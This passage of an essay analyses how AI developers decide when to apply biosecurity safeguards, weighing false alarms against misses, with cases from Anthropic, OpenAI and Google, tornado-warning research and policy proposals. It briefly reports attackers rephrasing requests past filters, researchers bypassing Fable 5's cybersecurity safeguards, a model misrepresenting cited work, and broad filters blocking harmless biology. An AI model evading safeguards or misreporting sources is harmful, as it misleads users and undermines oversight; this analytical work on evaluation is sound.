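| Monitoring | $2.5 billion | $20 million | 0.8% |
| Narrow filters for weapons-related requests | $6.25 billion | $180 million | 2.8% |
| Broad biology filters, with trusted access | $3.75 billion | $800 million | 17.6% |
| Three-month delay | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 50% |

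A positive result puts the probability at 36%, so the developer should use the first three responses but not delay release. A negative result puts it at 4%, and the developer should still monitor the model and filter weapons-related requests. A negative result from the weak test puts it at 11%, which leads to the same two responses. The weak test's lower sensitivity therefore doesn't change the decision, although it did when the developer had to choose between using every response and using none.

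Relying on the single threshold of 7.4% can also lead to a poor choice. At 11%, the full package is better than no safeguards, but monitoring and narrow filters alone are better still, because the burden of the broad filters on harmless users would outweigh the added protection for the public.

Without trusted access, broad filters might cost harmless users $2 billion instead of $800 million. The threshold for using the filters would then be about 35%, and a positive test result would barely justify them.

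Anthropic already does something like this. It treats both Claude Opus 5 and the more capable Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. However, it applies wider biology restrictions to Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1.

Grading safeguards works only if the developer can estimate what each step adds. Attackers may rephrase requests that a narrow filter blocks, in which case the narrow filter prevents less harm than tests suggest and the broad filter prevents more. If a stronger measure has a lower threshold than the one before it, the developer should treat the two as a single step.

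### Why releasing weights needs the lowest probability of hazard

A developer can withhold a model's weights and offer only a hosted version with filters, but once it releases the weights, it can't filter or monitor other people's copies.

Suppose withholding a model's weights would avert all the harm until another developer released an equally capable open-weight model three months later. B is then $25 billion. If wrongly withholding the weights costs $5 billion, the threshold is 16.7%, compared with 28.6% for safeguards on a closed model at the same cost. If the other release comes a year later instead, B is $100 billion and the threshold falls to 4.8%. Wrongly withholding the weights would then have to cost $40 billion for the threshold to reach 28.6%.

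The developer of a closed model can also correct a miss after release. If a retest after one month would catch half of all misses, the average cost of a miss falls from $12.5 billion to about $8.3 billion, and the threshold for adding safeguards at launch rises from 28.6% to 37.5%. Retesting an open-weight model can reveal a miss but can't undo it. Developers therefore have good reason to release a hosted version first and publish the weights later, once stronger tests and a few months of use have lowered the probability of hazard enough, if they do.

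A developer that releases a model's weights should also test what the model can do after further training, because users could do that training themselves and a test of the original model alone would miss any ability it could add. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one further on biology, as a determined attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High level.

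### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Developers rarely explain their decisions by stating how likely the possible outcomes are and how bad each would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve companies, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure either. Outsiders therefore have to infer a developer's tolerance for risk from the safeguards it chooses.

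In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them, which implies a fairly low threshold for applying safeguards. Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that had reached the relevant capability threshold and for any model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it, so an inconclusive test led to safeguards.

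These safeguards also placed a fairly small burden on users. The filters covered a narrow class of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, and Anthropic designed them to stop long chains of help with a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. It reported only a moderate increase in computing costs. The security measures were more demanding, with over 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. In the table of graded responses, narrow filters have a threshold of 2.8%, and a developer that can't rule out a hazard could easily be above that.

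Preparation also made the decision easier. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began work on the protections because it expected future models to need them, although its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. A developer with a precise filter ready can act on weak evidence without delaying a release or blocking much harmless work. A year later, Anthropic had no such filter for the broader risks of Fable 5, and biologists had harmless work blocked as a result.

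OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

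Google's framework adds an extra stage by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that a model should set off a warning before it becomes dangerous. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift. That gave the company a reason to test further and take precautions without having to conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

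Precautionary decisions can leave it unclear which of a developer's commitments apply. Anthropic called its ASL-3 decision "precautionary and provisional". In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant the company had technically kept an earlier commitment. The distinction doesn't affect the safeguards, but it matters for any other commitment that applies only once a model has definitely crossed the threshold. A developer should therefore say whether a precautionary decision triggers those commitments too.

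Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Its later models were more capable, and by June 2026 the same kind of filter had become one of its standard safeguards. The original alarm may have been correct, but a provisional measure can easily become permanent if no one sets a date to review it.

### Three judgments on novel weapons

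Anthropic has been less willing to treat a model as having crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, when the evidence is uncertain. It judged that Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all fell short, though Mythos 5 came closest. Anthropic placed that model near the threshold and thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a plan with the model. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the other three teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

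This is suggestive, but six teams is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge had made no difference, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic cited Mythos 5's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also thought AI systems tend to do worse in real projects than in well-defined tests, although its evidence for this came mainly from software engineering.

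In September, the evidence for Mythos 5.1 was a little weaker. In a similar crop exercise with five teams, the specialists did slightly better than the non-specialists. But graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic also added two weaknesses to its list. The model sometimes misrepresented what cited work had found, though it almost never invented citations, and it produced plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

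Anthropic reports that better prompts and tools partly corrected these weaknesses, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. An evaluator deciding whether to clear a model should give the correctable weaknesses little weight, because a well-resourced team would have time to correct them.

Independent reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but their agreement adds only modest support because they relied on the evidence Anthropic had published. They recommended letting an outside assessor also see the unpublished data and ask follow-up questions, which would be a much better check for both misses and false alarms.

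In Anthropic's November exercises for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. This figure can't be compared with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5 because the tasks were too different. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will detect a dangerous model in advance.

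Anthropic cleared all three models but put broad biology filters on the public versions. The two decisions are consistent, because in the illustrative table broad filters make sense at any probability above 17.6%, well below "more likely than not".

However, filters do little to stop some of the actors that CB-2 concerns. Anthropic thought that a determined, sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted Mythos 5, for example by stealing the model. Filters would prevent almost none of the harm from such an attacker, and better security would help more.

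### Whether the definition favours "not crossed"

Some critics argue that a threshold like CB-2 makes a miss more likely because it describes a finished weapon. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could take a team from design to deployment, so evaluators have to test parts of the process. They can then conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold if it does poorly on just one part, or if the result for that part is unclear.

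An evaluator who requires a model to pass every test can miss many hazardous models, even when each test is fairly good. Suppose that a dangerous project has five steps, and that a model able to help with all of them has a 90% chance of passing the test for each. If the tests are independent, the model will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the evaluator will miss 41% of these models. With ten steps, the miss rate is 65%.

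A missing step can still be a good reason to clear a model, because the team can't build the weapon if there is a necessary step that neither it nor the model can do. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire people for many of the steps that the model does badly. The evaluator should therefore ask whether only a world-leading specialist could supply the missing step.

The Mythos 5 decision shows how uncertainty can be counted in only one direction. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, and it included this among the limitations it weighed against the model having crossed the threshold. But this is a limitation of the evaluation. It makes a successful design less convincing as evidence of capability, but it isn't evidence that the designs would fail, so it should widen the evaluator's range for p in both directions.

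The definition alone doesn't create the bias, because CB-1 also describes a finished weapon. When the evidence is inconclusive, Anthropic assumes that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, but under similar uncertainty it assumes that the model hasn't crossed CB-2. A developer can choose which assumption to make based on the consequences of a false alarm and a miss.

The wording of the threshold also affects which dangers it covers. In May 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2 to focus on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this excludes other ways a model could help produce a novel weapon. A model that made an expert team twice as likely to succeed, without replacing any of its members, might not count. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up such teams and materially improve their chances. Its judgment on CB-2 may be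 correct under the new wording and still leave out much of the danger.

### From a single line to an overall judgment

Anthropic's general policy has moved away from thresholds that switch a fixed set of protections on or off. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in early 2026, relies more on regular reports that assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

An overall assessment suits the weighing of false alarms against misses better than a single capability threshold does. The probability of hazard rises gradually with a model's score, so it makes little sense for protections to jump from none to all when the score rises by a hundredth. An overall assessment can also account for how well the safeguards work, which a capability threshold leaves out.

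The disadvantage of relying on overall judgment is that outsiders can't easily tell when a developer has changed its standards. Under the 2025 rule, anyone could check whether Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections to a model when it couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities. A judgment that overall risk is "low" is much harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry. California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but a violation is hard to show when the company has promised only to use its judgment.

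A developer could keep the flexibility and still make a commitment that outsiders can check. It would publish the value of p at which it intends to use each response, then its estimate of p for each new model. Readers could dispute the estimate, but they would see if the developer had raised a threshold.

### Warning levels and the case against weak triggers

Intermediate warning levels are another way to limit developers' discretion. Under this proposal, developers would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 but add earlier triggers based on measurements, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. Once a model set off a trigger, the developer would have to explain any decision not to add protections.

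The Mythos results show how hard it is to choose a trigger. A trigger set at "saves 30 working days" would have gone off for Mythos 5 (72.5 days) but not for Mythos 5.2 (15 days), simply because Anthropic had changed the task. A trigger set at "a non-specialist team beats a specialist team" would have gone off for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but with so few teams, that could easily have happened by chance. A useful trigger needs a task that stays the same from model to model and enough participants to give a stable result.

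One can reasonably argue against acting on weak evidence. With five independent triggers that each have a 10% chance of going off for a harmless model, 41% of harmless models would set off at least one. If each trigger led to broad biology filters, vaccine researchers would lose access to many harmless models. Developers might also avoid running informative tests if any worrying result committed them to an expensive response.

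These objections apply mainly to burdensome responses. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being hazardous, which in the illustrative table justifies monitoring but not filters. The test in the worked decision flags 40% of harmless models, so a positive result raises the probability only to 4.4%. That is above the 2.8% threshold for narrow filters but far below the threshold for broad ones. The developer should add the narrow filters and run a better test before going further.

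A developer that acts on weak evidence should set a date for a better test and say which result would lead it to relax the safeguards. It can reduce the burden on users before the model is cleared. Anthropic, for example, narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 without reversing its judgment that the model was dangerous.

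## Reporting results so that warnings stay credible

A developer can add safeguards to its own model based on its own tests, but governments, customers and other developers will act on a warning only if they believe it. Many forecasters worry that each false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning. If they are right, C understates the harm of a false alarm, because it counts only lost work and delayed releases.

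### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Researchers have studied this question most closely for tornadoes, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The study didn't measure whether people ignored warnings, so some unmeasured difference between areas could explain part of the result.

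Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within a month of one of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. For each 10-point rise in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that someone had taken any protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, fell by about 39%.

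However, the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced did not predict what they did. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. People are unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they didn't notice, so counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. The response rate was also only 11%.

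Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. They had enough data to rule out, at the 95% level, that a 10-point rise in the ratio lowered the odds of acting by more than about 6%. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who take shelter remember the times when no tornado came. But Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, while Trainor and colleagues asked about a very recent one, which people probably remembered better.

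Experimental evidence is also inconclusive. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. But Lim and colleagues note that lowering the false-alarm ratio in the same experiment did not significantly improve compliance. Adding a probability to the warning helped more.

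Repeated false alarms from a single system may be worse. Nautilus reports that in Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". Even there, the director of the senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared. Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes reduce compliance, but by much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies.

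### What a known miss does to trust

Misses also damage trust, but people respond to them differently than to false alarms. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, which Nautilus also describes, participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Participants whose forecast was prone to false alarms spent less when there was a warning, while those whose forecast was prone to misses spent more with or without a warning, because they had stopped trusting its all-clears.

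Volcano warnings offer real examples of how people react to false alarms and misses. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to have been justified, although no eruption followed. The failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari led to lasting criticism. We can't tell from these cases how much trust each kind of error usually destroys, because they are few and famous, and deaths attract more attention than an unnecessary evacuation.

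An evaluator can include lost trust in the threshold formula. In the last section's example, B was $12.5 billion, C was $1 billion and the threshold was 7.4%. Suppose the evaluator expects to give one more correct warning of the same importance, and a false alarm now would make others 2 percentage points less likely to act on that later warning. This adds $0.25 billion to C and raises the threshold to 9.1%. If the drop is 10 points, the threshold rises to 15.3%. Trust lost when a miss becomes public is added to B instead, which lowers the threshold. But because B is much larger than C, a dollar added to B moves the threshold much less than a dollar added to C.

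The tornado results can't be used to estimate the size of the drop for AI warnings. People under a tornado warning know within an hour or so whether a tornado came, and in the surveys by Lim and colleagues, the average respondent's county had about 12 warnings in five years. AI evaluators issue few warnings, and nobody sees the outcome. Their audience is also largely officials and companies, who can read the evidence themselves.

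The findings about how people judge a warning probably carry over better. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning given without good cause. An evaluator can't always avoid the first kind, but can show that a warning had good cause by publishing the reasons for it. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism. It would also help to report a probability, such as a 36% chance that the model is hazardous, instead of calling the model dangerous. Later tests that clear the model then wouldn't contradict the earlier report.

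### When a correct warning looks false

When a warning leads to effective safeguards, no attack happens and the warning looks like a false alarm. Forecasters have a milder version of this problem. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. The storm was extreme, but the damage on shore also depended on the tides and the shape of the coast. The buoy's reading confirmed that the danger had been real, but AI evaluators have no equivalent measurement.

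Years without an epidemic are very weak evidence about whether a model was hazardous, even if it had no safeguards. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 36% chance of being hazardous. By Righetti's estimates, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 1% if it is hazardous and 0.15% if it isn't. After one year without an epidemic, the probability that the model is hazardous falls from 36% to 35.8%. After ten such years, it is still 34%. With safeguards, it would fall even less. A decade without an epidemic is therefore weak support for claims that the warnings were exaggerated or that a developer's safeguards worked.

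Reports of attempted misuse can also be misread. Raj Panjabi's *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) discusses Anthropic's disclosure of five suspicious cases. He writes that most readers conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked and there is nothing to worry about. He thinks it is more useful to ask what the AI could and could not have helped the person do.

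Evaluators can measure how much a model's safeguards limit its help without waiting for an attack. They can give testers the same tasks with the safeguards on and off and report the difference. If the model helps a great deal without safeguards and very little with them, the safeguards are blocking help that an attacker could use, though the test can't show whether anyone would have tried. Evaluators should publish this comparison along with the warning, because a defence written years later will look like an excuse.

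### Developers who test their own models

Readers have reason to distrust a developer's report on its own model, because the developer may exaggerate the danger to make the model sound powerful, or play it down to avoid safeguards and delays that would reduce sales.

Some warnings about a model also advertise it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". Anthropic's estimate of how much time Mythos 5 saved biologists is evidence of risk, but a drug company could read it as a reason to buy.

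Yet Anthropic judged three Mythos models in a row to be below its threshold for novel weapons, and a company that wanted publicity could have announced the opposite. Its broad biology filters also annoyed paying customers. Some outsiders have reached similar conclusions. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on AI-enabled biological weapons from the research institute RAND, as saying in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

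More precedents support the suspicion that companies play down risks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists several from other industries: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies promoted flawed research, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Some AI companies have also made their models look better on ordinary benchmarks by testing several variants or comparing their models with competitors' outdated scores. A developer can similarly make a model look safer by reporting only results obtained with the safeguards on.

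These examples show that companies can mislead the public about safety, but they don't show that AI developers have hidden dangerous biological results. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards in 2025 when their evidence was inconclusive, which doesn't fit a policy of playing risks down. But those safeguards were a relatively small burden. A finding that forced a developer to delay a major release would be a better test of its honesty.

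Both suspicions can be true of the same company at different times. It may stress how powerful its model is when seeking customers and how harmless it is when a regulator threatens to intervene. Outside testing reduces both problems. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a group of organizations led by FAR.AI. It had already won a similar contract from the US government. But SecureBio also helped build the automated tests Anthropic uses for known biological weapons. Regulators who rely on it gain independence from the developer's commercial interests, but they may still overlook the same things the developer does.

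### What a credible report contains

STREAM, the reporting standard mentioned earlier, lets readers check a developer's claims without guessing at its motives. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests and gives preliminary guidance on human trials. The table lists the parts that matter most for judging false alarms and misses.

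| Part of the report | What STREAM asks for | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The capability and threat the test concerns, a sample question, and which results would rule the danger in or out | Whether the score is relevant to the threshold |
| Baselines | Who the human participants were, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's | Whether the score is high |
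| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the methods used to get its best performance | Whether a low score reflects the model or the test |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs, the spread of results and scores under other test conditions | Whether a repeat could give a different answer |
| Conclusion | What evidence would have reversed it, whether the developer registered this in advance, and any notable disagreements | Whether the evidence could have changed the decision |

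Small omissions can make a result impossible to interpret. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. STREAM says such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow them unless the developer documents them well.

The requirement in the last row of the table is the hardest to meet. Anthropic's judgments on novel weapons did not meet it, as Mowshowitz complained. The company could have written, for example, that it would judge the threshold crossed if at least four of ten non-specialist teams matched the median specialist team. Readers might disagree with the number, but they could check whether the company had kept to it.

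STREAM also recommends that developers state how long they had to interpret the results before release, and that they predict how models will perform in the near future. Knowing the time available helps readers spot a rushed clearance. Without the predictions, evaluators would have no record of forecasts that later tests can prove wrong.

A complete report can still describe a bad test, because STREAM assesses the reporting and not the evaluation itself. But if a developer fully documented a saturated quiz, readers would be able to see that it was saturated.

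### What to leave out

Publishing some details could help an attacker. A sample question might reveal a useful fact, and a description of a weak safeguard might show people how to get around it. Even saying which kind of attack worries the evaluators most could draw attention to it. Published test questions can also contaminate later models' scores.

Most of what readers need, such as the number of runs, the participants' qualifications and the result that would have changed the decision, is of little use to someone making a weapon. STREAM recommends that developers give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

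The value of such a statement depends on what the third-party reviewers saw. Confirming that a confidential appendix exists tells readers almost nothing. The statement would be useful if the reviewers said whether they had the raw results, could ask for more tests and agreed with the conclusion. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, so secrecy should cover only the details that need it.

### How governments use the reports

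The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how they can do so ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). The Code is voluntary and applies to models that pose "systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. The Code addresses both misses and false alarms by encouraging safeguards that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

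Developers have a lot of freedom in how they test and report. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that regulators struggle to compare companies because the companies use different methods, baselines and formats. Trusted access also gets less attention in evaluations, and regulators can't easily see what a developer does when worrying evidence appears after release.

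The report makes nine recommendations, and its priorities include a standard format for reporting uplift, separate evaluations of trusted access, and a named response for each capability threshold. A standard format would help readers notice that one company's "no material uplift" came from a trial with ten people per group and another's from a trial with 75 per group. But it might also encourage developers to keep using an outdated test because regulators expect it, so the format should specify what developers report and leave them free to improve the test.

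GovAI also wants developers to report how well their safeguards work, but its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concluded in June that there was no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. Until there is one, a regulator will have trouble telling a model with good safeguards from one that nobody has yet tried to misuse.

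Others want governments to decide in advance how to respond to each warning. RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) proposes an "if-then" framework for specialized AI tools that work with biological data, in which a specified policy response follows if a tool reaches a specified hazardous capability. The framework also includes steps policymakers can take before a tool reaches that capability. It is meant for both public and private decision-makers, unlike the warning levels discussed in the last section, which would bind a single company.

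Panjabi gives an example of how a trigger can prevent both errors. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, and the US national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed on a trigger, which was sustained transmission between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unexpected rise in cases and advised waiting. The trigger kept them from overreacting and would have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

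For AI, Panjabi proposes three triggers, each paired with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
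| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

The first two actions are mainly ways to detect that the trigger has been met, so governments would need them beforehand. The third is closer to a response, but "substantially" needs a number, which could be a 10-point rise in novices' success rate in a laboratory trial. Bird flu was also an easier case because transmission between people is a fairly clear event. SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line, so any AI trigger will be somewhat arbitrary. It would still be better to debate the number before a warning is issued.

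### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government acted on a report of a safeguard failure without any public trigger of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

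Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Access returned on 1 July. The reported failure was unrelated to biology, but people who used the model for other work lost access too. By the same calculation as for a delayed launch, users lost at least as much from 18 days without Fable 5 as from a year of its launch filters, although Anthropic's other models remained available.

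Whether the suspension was a false alarm depends on how serious the failure was, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Anthropic. The company says the technique revealed only minor, previously known software flaws that less capable models could also find. It had an obvious commercial reason to say so, but it also named eight other models that it said could reproduce the most serious result, including two from OpenAI and one from China. Outsiders can test that claim. The government may have had other evidence that it didn't publish.

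Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, so the alarm still inconvenienced users after the models became available again.

The case shows why developers need to plan for a partial response. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says companies should now consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans, though with some loss of privacy. Similarly, a developer facing a biological warning would benefit from being able to turn off one field of use without withdrawing the whole model.

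Governments also need a way to tell a minor failure from a serious one. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a safeguard failure on how much capability the failure adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is the same marginal comparison evaluators use for new models. Companies that sell AI would benefit from low scores, so someone else should assign them. If the companies and the government agree beforehand which scores justify a fix and which justify a suspension, researchers can report a weakness without wondering whether their report will cut off every user.
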